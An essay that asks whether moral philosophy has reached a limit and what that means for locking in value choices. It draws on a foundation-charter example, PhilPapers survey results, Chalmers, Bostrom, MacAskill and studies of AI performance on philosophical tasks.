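# Has moral philosophy reached its limit? What the answer means for leaving value choices to the future

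## The argument and the choice it is meant to guide

Moral philosophy is the study of how people should live, what they owe to one another and which beings count when they act. Philosophers have debated these questions for well over two thousand years and still disagree about the fundamentals. Their disagreement matters in practice because some choices about values outlast the people who make them. The drafters of a constitution or a religious endowment, for example, can include a moral judgement that their successors have no power to amend. Fixing a value choice so that later people cannot change it is called *lock-in*. One argument against lock-in is that further thought should lead to new moral conclusions, unless moral philosophy has already gone as far as it can. People who have the benefit of that thought would then be better placed to make lasting choices.

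Suppose the founder of a perpetual foundation is drafting its charter and must decide whether to restrict its beneficiaries to human beings for ever. Under the restriction, no future trustee could spend money on the welfare of animals, or of any other non-human being that might turn out to matter. She has thought about it a fair amount and is 60% confident that the restriction is right. She therefore sees a 40% chance that it is a mistake, and the draft clause has no amendment procedure. If the argument works, she has a reason to leave the clause out, or at least to let later trustees revise it.

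### The five steps

Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

1. Human philosophy is not at its ceiling.
2. Serious moral reasoning will continue.
3. Greater philosophical sophistication will produce new moral conclusions.
4. Those conclusions will tend to be better than the ones people hold now.
5. So people today should, other things equal, leave lasting value choices open.

*Philosophical sophistication* here means the quality of the concepts, arguments, methods and awareness of alternatives that a community of thinkers has at a given time. A *ceiling* is a level of sophistication that a given kind of thinker cannot pass, however long it works.

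A *new moral conclusion* is a moral judgement that informed people do not hold today, or a marked change from their present confidence in one. The definition includes changes of confidence because much of what philosophers hope for is stronger support for existing views. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, expects future thinkers to reject some dominant moral views for very good reasons and to find much better support for views that some people already hold, just as astronomers now have better reasons than the ancient sage who called the stars large fires. If informed people are about as unsure as the founder is, a rise in confidence from 60% to 95% would count as a new conclusion, as would a reversal.

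People can also change their moral judgements without changing their conduct. The entry *Progress* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example close to the founder's problem: people in Western societies are more likely than a few decades ago to accept that animals have a moral status of their own, and many find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still eat what it produces.

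A *moral insight* is a new moral conclusion that improves on the one it replaces. *Drift*, by contrast, is a change in moral belief caused by something other than better reasons or better information. Forecasts of moral change often leave open which of the two to expect. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) is sure that future people's moral attitudes will differ from ours, and suggests that vegetarianism may become as widely upheld as tolerance of interracial relationships. She also recalls that temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago and has left hardly a trace. That change may have been drift, since the cause could have faded without anyone refuting its campaigners.

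The meaning of "better" in step 4 depends on what morality is, which is disputed. *Moral realism* is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants; *anti-realism* is the view that there are none. According to the Stanford entry, realists think moral progress is the discovery of such truths. Pragmatists see it as solving the problems that arise when people live together, and one of them, Philip Kitcher, speaks of "progress from" a bad situation rather than "progress to" a fixed goal. An anti-realist can therefore accept step 4, reading "better" as better informed, more consistent, or better at dealing with the problem at hand. Only someone who thinks that no moral view improves on any other in any sense has to reject it.

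### What the short form takes for granted

People usually shorten the argument to the claim that we should expect new moral conclusions unless philosophy has reached its limit. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a paper on reducing extreme risks from artificial intelligence, puts it even more briefly, saying it is "unlikely humanity's moral development is complete". The paper gives this, together with the possibility that moral catastrophes are already under way, as a reason to improve our values early, before powerful technology amplifies whatever value systems happen to exist.

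The short form covers only the first three steps and supports at most the first. Moral philosophy could have plenty of room to improve and still not improve, because a society could censor moral inquiry or let it die out for lack of trained people. Even if moral philosophy became more sophisticated, it might not reach new verdicts. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), observes that philosophical arguments typically lead to sophisticated disagreement, in which defenders of a view learn which extra commitments they need to escape an objection, accept them, and return with a stronger version of their view. If every camp did this for another three centuries, the arguments would be far better, but the founder might find opinion divided much as it is now.

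Even if new conclusions do come, the founder has no reason to wait for them unless they are likely to be improvements. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the research group Forethought, offers a hopeful comparison. Very few ways of shaping metal make a machine that flies, yet aircraft are everywhere because people designed for flight. Perhaps future people will home in on a very good future in the same way, even if very few possible futures are that good. But engineers wanted flight and could see when they had achieved it, so the comparison assumes that people will want a very good future and be able to recognize one. Forethought does not take this for granted, and its series *Better Futures* has separate sections on whether most people will aim at the good and on an argument against one form of convergence.

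*Convergence* is growing agreement on an answer among people who study the question. Chalmers measures it by comparing how much they agree at the start and end of a period on the answer that is dominant at the end. He also requires that answer to be true, since a community can converge on a mistake. Step 4 requires only improvement, which is different from universal agreement and less demanding.

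### Four kinds of ceiling

The first step concerns where human philosophy stands now, which is easily confused with whether it has a limit at all. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), a paper on designing computers for morally loaded settings, distinguishes a "final view" of ethics, on which a definitive answer to how to live is available in principle, from a "work in progress view", on which ethics must always remain unfinished. Someone who holds the final view believes that inquiry could one day be complete, but it does not follow that it is complete now or will be within ten thousand years. Someone who holds the work in progress view can still think that human beings will get stuck, since an endless task may be too hard for them.

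Thinkers can get stuck for several reasons. Only one of them would vindicate what people believe now.

That one is exhaustion, which means there is nothing left to find. The best present views would then contain no errors that reasoning could remove, and the founder could safely lock them in if she had caught up with them. (At 60% she either has not, or the question has no determinate answer.) Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), give strong grounds for doubting that anyone is in this position. They argue against any account of moral progress that fixes its content in advance, but their reasoning also applies here. People have often been wrong about morality, and the sources of those errors are still present, including motivated reasoning and the persistence of false beliefs despite correction. A realist who claimed that nothing was left to find would have to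 hold that people can now discern all the moral facts. Constructivists, who take valid norms to be those that an idealised process of reasoning would yield, could not support the claim either, because actual reasoning always takes place in less than ideal conditions.

A sceptic can conclude that moral philosophy is exhausted for a different reason. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), some philosophers respond to the lack of consensus in their field by retreating to the claim that its questions are not truth-apt, meaning that they do not have true or false answers. On that view, there was never anything to find. Talk of moral error then loses most of its meaning, although people can still get facts wrong or hold inconsistent views, and later people could correct both.

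A limit of ability is much less comfortable. Chalmers attributes to Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen the view that human beings are not clever enough to answer the big questions of philosophy. If they are right and the limit extends to the founder's question, she may well be mistaken, and no human trustee will ever reason their way to the correction. This would not support her restriction, but it would remove the main reason for leaving the decision to later human beings. However, other kinds of thinkers may not share the limit, and it may not cover every moral question. People who could never find the fundamental principles of morality might still notice that a particular exclusion rests on a false belief about what animals can feel.

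Suppose instead that the minds are good enough but the methods cannot settle the questions. Chalmers's diagnosis of philosophy is close to this. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly all of them accept, and scientists start from observations, but philosophers arguing for a strong conclusion almost always need some premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. He adds that an individual may know the conclusion of a good argument even when peers reject it. So if the limit lies in the methods, some people may already be free of the error, but the community has no agreed way to tell who they are. Philosophers could keep reaching new conclusions with no accepted test to separate insights from drift. If a founder wrote "the trustees may widen the class of beneficiaries once moral philosophers agree", the clause would never take effect. Better methods would lift this limit, so it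 is a true ceiling only if humans cannot find any.

Finally, the returns to further work may become so small that progress stalls in practice, even though nothing makes it impossible. Chalmers writes that argument eliminates areas of philosophical space "only in small fragments at a time", and rarely rules out a major view such as utilitarianism, which judges conduct by its effect on total well-being. In this case people can still correct the remaining errors, but slowly. Whether waiting is worthwhile then depends on how long one can wait, and a perpetual foundation can wait longer than most. But even endless time doesn't guarantee large gains. If each century brought half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement over all future centuries would be only twice that of the first.

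### Bostrom's warning

The best-known modern case against fixing values comes from Nick Bostrom, in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines that people have learned to install any final goal they like in a machine far more intelligent than they are, and that the machine may gain enough of an advantage to determine the whole future. Bostrom thinks that if people tried to choose the right goal directly, they would almost certainly get it wrong, for two reasons. First, no ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Second, every past age held moral beliefs that now look glaringly deficient. Medieval Europeans thought it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner tortured to death, and slavery in the American South had the full support of law and custom a century and a half before he wrote. Bostrom concludes,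 "Very likely, we are still laboring under one or more grave moral misconceptions." Locking in a final value based on present convictions would risk making those misconceptions permanent.

The survey that Chalmers reports supports the claim about majorities. Of the professional philosophers who responded in 2009, 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology (the family of theories built on duties and constraints), 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, while 32% gave some other answer. If one of the three theories is true, at least 74% of those philosophers did not favour it. Bostrom's "must be wrong" slightly overstates the point, since someone who suspends judgement has made no mistake, but that offers the founder little reassurance. The historical evidence is harder to weigh. It shows that past moral views were wrong by today's standards, and we can only infer by induction that today's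 standards also contain errors. Derek Parfit's remark on the youth of non-religious ethics makes that inference somewhat easier to accept.

Bostrom also argues that even someone who had found the right moral theory could ruin it by getting the details wrong. He uses the example of hedonism, the theory that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue, because it is unusually simple. Even so, it leaves open whether some pleasures rank above others, whether pleasures can cancel out pains, and whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. Each extra claim that has to be right lowers the odds that all of them are. The founder's clause has the same weakness on a smaller scale. She could be right to favour human beings and still define "human beings" badly, for instance by saying nothing about embryos or people in a permanent vegetative state.

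His warning starts from present errors and the five steps start from room for growth, but both depend on someone being able to correct the errors. Bostrom would let the superintelligence do part of the reasoning, because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. This is *deference*, which means acting on another's judgement, or leaving a decision to it, because you think it is more likely to be right. Deferring to a superintelligence gets around a limit on human ability, but the founder can defer only to later human trustees. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* also notes a persistent scepticism about relying on experts at all to settle philosophical beliefs.

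Some opponents of lock-in base their case on who is entitled to decide, rather than on who is likelier to be right. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, also about advanced AI, objects to any small subset of humanity, such as a company, a government or a nation, directly deciding how the future goes. That objection could apply even to a founder whose moral views were flawless, and it does not depend on any of the five steps.

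### Other things equal

The philosopher William MacAskill draws the practical conclusion on the largest scale. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he wants as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. As an ideal, he proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which people, safe from calamity, would debate for many centuries if necessary about the nature of the good life. In another passage, quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers open-minded and morally exploratory values to parochial ones if lock-in is coming anyway, but considers it better still to remove the risk of lock-in. The founder has three corresponding options: she can entrench the restriction, entrench a duty to keep re-examining it, or leave her successors free.

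Leaving the restriction open to change would give her *option value*, the expected benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. She estimates a 40% chance that the restriction is wrong, and entrenching it would make that mistake permanent. But there is a 60% chance that it is right, and trustees who are free to change it might then abandon a sound rule because fashions had changed or a determined faction had captured the board. Step 4 gives her grounds to expect more insight than drift, but to work out what the open clause is worth, she also needs some estimate of how often such trustees would correct a mistake and how often they would introduce one.

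## Whether human philosophy is at or near a limit

The founder's main reason to leave her clause open holds only if later people can find mistakes that she cannot. Nobody can directly observe a limit on human philosophy, so people who argue about whether one exists start from what philosophers have achieved so far and ask what would explain it.

### How far philosophers have come to agree

Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions far less than scientists have on theirs. These questions include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. He thinks philosophy has made progress, but much less than mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

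To see how far agreement had grown since 1809, for example, he would use the questions that members of a field considered big in 1809. People regard a question as big partly because they disagree about it, so any field looks divided if we judge it by its current big questions. If a field does settle questions, we will see that in how much its members agree on the old ones.

One of the measures of agreement he suggests is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement we observe with the disagreement we would get if people answered at random:

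alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. If half of all pairs of philosophers would disagree by chance, but only a quarter do, alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers instead compares two famous lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it, and have come close on almost none. Some of this gap probably reflects how the two men chose their problems. Hilbert wanted problems that were hard but within reach, whereas Russell was writing an introduction for general readers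 and took up questions that had been open for centuries.

The best direct evidence comes from two surveys run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. The first, in November 2009, had 3,226 respondents, including many graduate students. Chalmers uses only the replies from the staff of 99 leading departments, most of them in the English-speaking analytic tradition. PhilPapers invited about 2,000 philosophers at these departments, and about 47% replied. They answered thirty questions by accepting or leaning towards one of a few options.

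The only answer to get more than 80% was that there is an external world and we can know about it, which 82% accepted. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer got less than 60%. In ethics, 56% favoured moral realism and 28% anti-realism, while no theory of right conduct got much more than a quarter of the replies.

The organisers ran the survey again in October and November 2020 with a much larger target group of 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The survey now had a hundred questions. Everyone received forty, and each of the other sixty went to a random sixth of the respondents, though anyone could answer more. Moral realism had 62% support. Respondents could now easily endorse more than one theory of right conduct, and many did. Virtue ethics got 37%, deontology 32% and consequentialism 31%.

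On questions from the longer list, about 82% of philosophers thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. So philosophers can largely agree on some particular moral questions even though they disagree about moral theory. We can't tell from the figures whether arguments led them to agree or whether the profession attracts people with similar politics.

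The philosophers surveyed are split on questions close to the founder's clause. Asked about eating animals and animal products, 48% considered both permissible, 27% would allow the products but not the meat, and 18% would allow neither. On environmental ethics, 51% preferred a view not centred on human beings and 42% preferred a human-centred one. The founder's 60% confidence in her restriction would not seem unusual to academic philosophers.

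For comparisons over time, the organisers used only the 2020 replies from a hundred departments like those of 2009, and they counted only people who endorsed a single option. The main results in ethics were:

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
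| Trolley problem: switch | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Trolley problem: don't switch | 7.6% | 11.9% |

Moral realism shows the largest apparent move towards agreement in this table. If we exclude people who chose neither side and set chance agreement at 50%, alpha for that question rose from about 0.12 to about 0.16. At that pace, alpha would take roughly two more centuries to reach 0.9. But each year had only several hundred respondents, so sampling noise alone could produce a shift this small.

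Elsewhere there is no sign of convergence. The combined share of the three theories of conduct fell, but this may be an artefact, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories at once and the comparison counts people who did so as "other". Opinion became slightly more divided on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Across the whole survey, some of the larger shifts were towards majority views and others towards minority ones.

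Among philosophers who answered both times, most swings were below two percentage points, which suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds. The group did move about four points away from consequentialism and about four towards virtue ethics.

Even philosophers' stated answers depend partly on the order of the questions. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among respondents who took a side, about 89% would switch the trolley if they met that case first, but only about 78% if they had already considered the footbridge. Question order therefore changed professional opinion more than the eleven years between surveys did. PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent, so we have only two surveys to compare, which is too few to tell whether philosophers have stopped making progress or are progressing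 slowly.

### Why arguments so rarely compel agreement

The immediate reason for this disagreement is that opponents can nearly always deny some premise without serious drawbacks, which Chalmers calls *premise deniability*. For him, a consensus premise is one that the community regards as undeniable, or at least thinks would have serious drawbacks to deny. An argument is decisive if it uses only consensus premises and consensus inferences. Philosophers have very few decisive arguments for strong conclusions.

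Someone might put this argument to the founder:

1. If a being's suffering matters in itself, a perpetual charity should not exclude that being for ever.
2. The suffering of pigs matters in itself.
3. So a perpetual charity should not exclude pigs for ever.

The founder can deny the first premise by saying that a charity may be partial, as a parent may be. She can also deny the second by saying that only beings capable of moral reasoning matter in themselves. Her critic will then ask about newborn babies. She can answer that what counts is belonging to a species whose normal adults can reason, and her critic will ask why species membership should matter so much. By now both understand the problem much better. The founder has taken on commitments that may surprise her, but nothing has forced her to give up the restriction.

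New facts do not remove the difficulty. Even if neuroscientists proved that pigs suffer exactly as people do, it would take a further premise to get from that fact to a conclusion about what charities ought to do, and such premises are often as controversial as the conclusion. In the 2020 survey, about 89% of those who answered thought that some cats are conscious and 65% thought that some fish are, yet nearly half of the respondents accepted eating animals. These views are consistent, because someone can think that animals matter and that eating them is permissible, but the results suggest that people can agree about animal minds and still disagree widely about ethics.

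Philosophers agree more often on negative claims than on positive ones. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge, such as a belief that is true by luck. Most philosophers concluded that knowledge cannot simply be justified true belief, but they continued to disagree about what it is. Chalmers considers results like this real but small, since they rarely answer a big question.

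A small philosophical result could be enough to correct the founder's clause. The clause excludes every non-human being for ever, and a claim that sweeping is easier to refute than to establish. Her successors would need only one convincing case of a non-human being that a charity like hers ought to be able to help, not a complete moral theory. People who insisted on the restriction could deny the case, as people deny other premises, but philosophers have had their clearest successes in refuting general claims with counterexamples.

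Better methods might produce more decisive arguments. Over the past century or so, philosophers have borrowed from logic, linguistics and the sciences, run experiments on people's philosophical judgements, and drawn on feminist thought and several cultural traditions. Chalmers thinks all of these efforts brought insight but none brought recent agreement on the big questions. He adds that some, including experimental philosophy, have mostly made people less confident in their answers. This still supports the argument against lock-in, because a marked loss of confidence is also a new moral conclusion. If the founder's successors became 30% confident in the restriction instead of 60%, they would have good reason to change it even without a consensus.

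### Whether agreement is the right test

Philosophers draw different conclusions from their field's lack of agreement. In "There Is No Progress in Philosophy", Eric Dietrich claims that philosophers are still wrestling with the problems that occupied the Greeks before Socrates. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls a reasonable optimism, arguing that philosophers have solved many problems of recurring types. *Boundary problems*, for example, arise when several claims about how one part of the world relates to another all seem true but cannot all be true. *Constitutive problems* ask what it is for something to be the case, such as what it is to know something.

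Much of this dispute depends on how we count questions. "The mind–body problem" names a topic, and people can discuss a topic for two thousand years while settling one question after another within it. Once a question is settled, people stop discussing it and use the old name for the next one. Chalmers accepts this and gives a moral example. Philosophers once treated whether all people are equal as a serious question. Most no longer do, though he attributes their agreement to a change in society at large. He replies that such cases show philosophy has made some progress, but that they are rarer in philosophy than in the sciences.

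He seems to be right about that comparison, but the argument against lock-in requires only that philosophy improve, which it can do more slowly than physics. Convergence is a poor guide to improvement because some philosophers can discover the truth without persuading the rest. If a third of philosophers discovered the truth about the moral status of animals by an excellent argument, and the rest denied one of its premises, a survey would show no consensus. That third might know the answer, but the profession would lack what Chalmers calls *collective knowledge*. A community cannot have collective knowledge while its experts seriously disagree, except perhaps where it defers to the few who know.

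Agreement can also mislead in the other direction, because philosophers may come to agree because of a powerful teacher or a change in fashion. Chalmers gives the example of the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which lost favour for decades after W. V. Quine attacked it. Quine's arguments mattered, but so did his standing in the profession and his influence on graduate students.

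Asking whether people agree about the quality of arguments may be more informative. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define a conceptual question as one that people can make progress on by debating, even though they have no accessible answer to check against and no accepted method for resolving it. They think arguments about such questions are easier to judge than final answers, especially when an argument appears alongside the claims it responds to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their critics can agree that the objection is sound for those cases, and that it is irrelevant if Alice was only talking about finite ones.

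On this measure, philosophy and its prospects both look better. Textbooks consist largely of arguments that both sides take seriously, and later philosophers have more of these to work with. But better arguments don't always lead to new conclusions, so this is stronger evidence that philosophy has not stopped than that people will end up with better moral views.

### What could explain the lack of progress

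Premise deniability describes the trouble but doesn't explain why philosophers have so few consensus premises. A popular explanation is that when people find a reliable method for some group of questions, as they did in physics and psychology, the group becomes a science, and the questions without such a method remain in philosophy. Chalmers grants this but points out that the new sciences often left the biggest old questions unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how mind and body are related. So something about the remaining questions must make them hard.

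He considers several other explanations, which have different implications for the founder. If there are no moral truths, nothing draws opinions together, so we should expect disagreement to continue however able people are. If philosophers are using words in different senses, they may agree more than they realise. If philosophers are too attached to their own views, or the profession rewards dissent, reforms might help. Another suggested explanation is that evolution did not favour people who were good at philosophy. That is probably true, but it is equally true of abstract mathematics, in which people have done very well.

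Chalmers thinks that each explanation may be partly right but that together they still leave a gap. He compares this to a key that does not fit a lock. A full explanation would identify what is distinctive about philosophical questions and which features of human minds or societies make them poorly suited to those questions. It would also show whether the key can be improved, which he leaves open.

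He himself thinks a perfect reasoner could answer philosophical questions. He has defended a *scrutability thesis*, that anyone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth. If he is right, people who miss a philosophical truth lack facts or reason badly, and any limit on philosophy depends on the kind of thinker doing it. Someone who thinks that basic moral principles do not follow from empirical facts can reject this thesis. If the principles don't follow from the facts, even perfect reasoners might start from different principles and never agree.

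### The argument that people are not clever enough

Colin McGinn holds that human minds cannot solve some philosophical problems because they cannot form the concepts needed. He calls this *cognitive closure*. A rat, for example, could not begin to learn number theory with any amount of time or training. McGinn thinks humans may be in the same position with problems such as how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, that problem has an ordinary answer, and another kind of mind might find it easy.

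Closure is hard to establish because a problem that nobody can solve looks the same, to the people working on it, as one that nobody has solved yet. Chalmers reports that Peter van Inwagen tries to get around this with an argument about probability. Answering the big questions takes some level of ability. Given how little progress humans have made, it is implausible that they are far above that level, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were exactly at it. So they are probably below it.

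Suppose there are ten levels of philosophical ability and humans are at level six. Before looking at the record, we give each level a 10% chance of being the one the big questions require. If they required level five or lower, humans would have ability to spare and should have answered them long ago. Humans have not, so we rule out levels one to five. The remaining five levels are still equally likely, so each now has a 20% chance. Humans can answer the questions only if they require level six, so on these assumptions there is an 80% chance that humans are not clever enough.

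Chalmers questions the assumption that it would be a coincidence for humans to be at the required level. People are just barely able to do advanced science and mathematics, yet over time they have answered a very wide range of questions in these subjects. This suggests that humans are at a special threshold, where a species that keeps working can answer a great many questions. Philosophical questions may or may not be among them, but a required level of six no longer looks like one arbitrary possibility among ten.

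Suppose, then, that we give level six a starting probability of 50% and divide the other 50% equally among the other nine levels, at about 5.6% each. Ruling out levels one to five, as before, leaves 50% on level six and about 22% on levels seven to ten combined. The chance that we are clever enough is therefore 50 ÷ 72, or about 69%.

Both calculations use the same evidence in the same way, so their results differ only because their starting probabilities differ. If p is the starting probability of level six and the other levels share the rest equally, the final probability that humans are able enough is 9p ÷ (5p + 4). This passes one half when p is about 31%, the point at which the conclusion changes from van Inwagen's to Chalmers's.

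Equal starting probabilities are less modest than they may seem, because the result depends on how finely we divide the scale. If the scale has a hundred levels and humans are at the sixtieth, the same reasoning rules out the first 59 and leaves 41. The chance that we are clever enough falls to 1 in 41, or about 2%, even though we have learned nothing new about philosophy.

We also have a reason to expect a species like ours to be near the minimum intelligence needed to do philosophy. The first animals that can reason in general terms and pass on what they learn will start doing so at once, and they will be writing philosophy long before evolution makes them much cleverer. This makes it less surprising that we can do philosophy but find it so hard. It supports Chalmers only up to a point, though, because a species that can do some philosophy may still be far from able to answer its biggest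 questions.

The calculation also rules out the lower levels too readily, because slow progress might have other causes, such as the small number of people who have ever worked on ethics without religious constraints. Suppose there were a 20% chance of seeing this little progress even if the required level were five or lower. With equal starting probabilities, the chance that we are clever enough would then rise from 20% to 33%, but the choice of starting probabilities still matters more than this change.

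The model's least realistic assumption is probably that all moral questions have the same required level, since some are easier than others. The required level for the founder's question could be well below the one for the fundamental principles of morality. If so, she still has a good reason to keep the clause open, even with an 80% chance of a limit on the fundamental questions.

Chalmers ends up neutral on whether humans can answer the big questions. He suggests that the poor record could be compatible with a hopeful future, because major progress may become possible only once philosophy reaches a certain level of sophistication. Philosophers might improve their concepts and methods for centuries while answering few of the big questions, and then begin to answer them. If philosophy hasn't yet reached that level, the surveys are very weak evidence of what it could achieve afterward.

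A community that will never reach that point would produce the same surveys. Chalmers therefore recommends the working assumption that we can answer the questions but haven't yet, and says we have to keep doing philosophy to find out. This is sensible for a philosopher, who loses little by trying, but a founder needs a probability. The evidence doesn't justify one close to zero or one hundred percent, and a reasonable range would include both 20% and 69%.

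### Other ways past a human limit

A limit on what unaided humans can do in philosophy need not be permanent. Chalmers notes that even if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, people could still increase their own intelligence, or build machines smarter than themselves that go on to build still smarter ones. Bostrom shares this hope in *Superintelligence*, where he speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, who barely manage it. If the comparison is fair, a mind built for philosophy might get much further without being unimaginably clever.

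Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think that artificial intelligence could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that it will probably speed up progress significantly. The comparison with writing is helpful because it shows that a community can become more capable without any change in its members' brains. Writing let people work through arguments too long to hold in memory and answer opponents they would never meet.

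There are a few measurements of how well machines do philosophy. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recruited 16 philosophy students, graduates and professors in China and followed them for three years. Each year the participants wrote questions that they expected to separate human answers from machine ones. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates, answered one question each, and a language model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them:

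| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model also scored higher on each of the six qualities that participants rated. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, the same participants still insisted that machines lacked originality and real philosophical depth. They may have been judging by reputation, or have noticed weaknesses in long conversations that a short written answer does not reveal. One participant described pressing a model on free will and said it returned to its first points.

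At most, the study shows that by 2025 a machine could write short philosophical answers that trained readers preferred to those of professional philosophers. Answering a set question well falls far short of making a discovery. The group was also small and lost members each year, several of the raters were undergraduates when the study began, and the professors had little incentive to write their best, since participants received 40 yuan a year.

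Judging arguments is closer to what moral progress requires, and Cooper and colleagues tested how well models do it. They collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions, about half of them written by language models. Experts scored each critique on several qualities, including how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. Cooper's team then compared models' ratings with the experts', mainly those of Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly every critique.

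One example concerns the old problem of deriving a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The experts rated the objection's strength 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better objection would be that the second premise already makes a moral claim, since Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones.

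Cooper and colleagues found that generally more capable models were also better at this task. Letting a model reason at length before answering usually did not help, although examples in the prompt could make it think more carefully and avoid some mistakes. They warn that a model could score well for poor reasons, because the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong and the machine-written ones were disproportionately weak.

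If skill at judging arguments rises with general capability, the 2025 scores and those of Meng's group are already out of date, because much more capable models have followed. The finding about extended reasoning is less encouraging. Developers have had great success training models to reason in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Ethics has no such check, and the same lack has held human philosophers back.

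Machines could also inherit our limits from our writing. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) discusses whether language models could keep up with changing opinion among, say, physicists, and describes them as mainly retrospective because their output reflects the views in their training texts. A machine that only reproduced the present spread of philosophical opinion would give the founder no more than the survey results already do.

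The most detailed case for optimism is *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He puts the chance that people could in principle build machines that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. Even if machines did not reach those answers, he thinks they would likely get closer than humans. He argues mainly by analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and gave them some philosophical knowledge as a by-product. Developers who aimed directly at philosophical ability should be able to do better. The analogy will persuade only people who agree that humans have a fair amount of philosophical knowledge, and he admits that careful reasoning might merely make a mind's beliefs consistent without correcting errors in its starting points.

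People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and one scheme he describes relies on this. Human philosophers would grade machines on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to build somewhat better machine philosophers, which would grade the next generation, and so on. The scheme fails if judges at some stage can't recognise work better than their own, or if excellent Kantians and excellent utilitarians turn out to be equally good at every stage. Bentham's Bulldog would treat agreement among separately trained machines as evidence that they were finding the truth. That evidence would be weaker because the machines would all have learned from the same human books.

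Carl Shulman's proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising, does not need philosophical judges. Developers would train several superintelligent machines to form beliefs in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and others to simplicity. Developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best. This would show which ways of thinking are reliable on checkable questions. The proposal also assumes that the same ways of thinking are reliable in ethics, which the founder could deny.

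## What the record of moral error and moral change supports

Philosophers' slow progress on their big questions is weak evidence about what people could still find out. The history of moral beliefs provides a different kind of evidence, because whole societies have been badly wrong about how to treat people. The founder can ask whether hers is likely to be an exception.

### Why every age should expect to be wrong

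John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic version of the argument. Mill observes that people who distrust their own judgement usually trust that of their "world", meaning their party, church, class or age. Which world they trust is an accident, since the same causes that made someone an Anglican in London would have made him a Confucian in Peking. Ages are as fallible as individuals, because each has held many opinions that later ages thought false or absurd. Mill concludes that later ages will certainly reject many opinions that are common now.

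One of Mill's examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill considered him just, tender-hearted and open-minded, and thought he wrote the best ethical work of antiquity. Marcus Aurelius still persecuted the Christians, because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve the ties that held society together. If Mill is right about him, a person can make a terrible moral mistake without being wicked, stupid or careless. So the founder can't reassure herself just because she means well and has thought hard.

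Mill considers the objection that, on this reasoning, nobody should ever act on an opinion. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but few people conclude that there should be no taxes. He replies that acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop people from refuting it. People can correct their errors through discussion and experience, and we can rely on their judgement only while those means of correction remain available.

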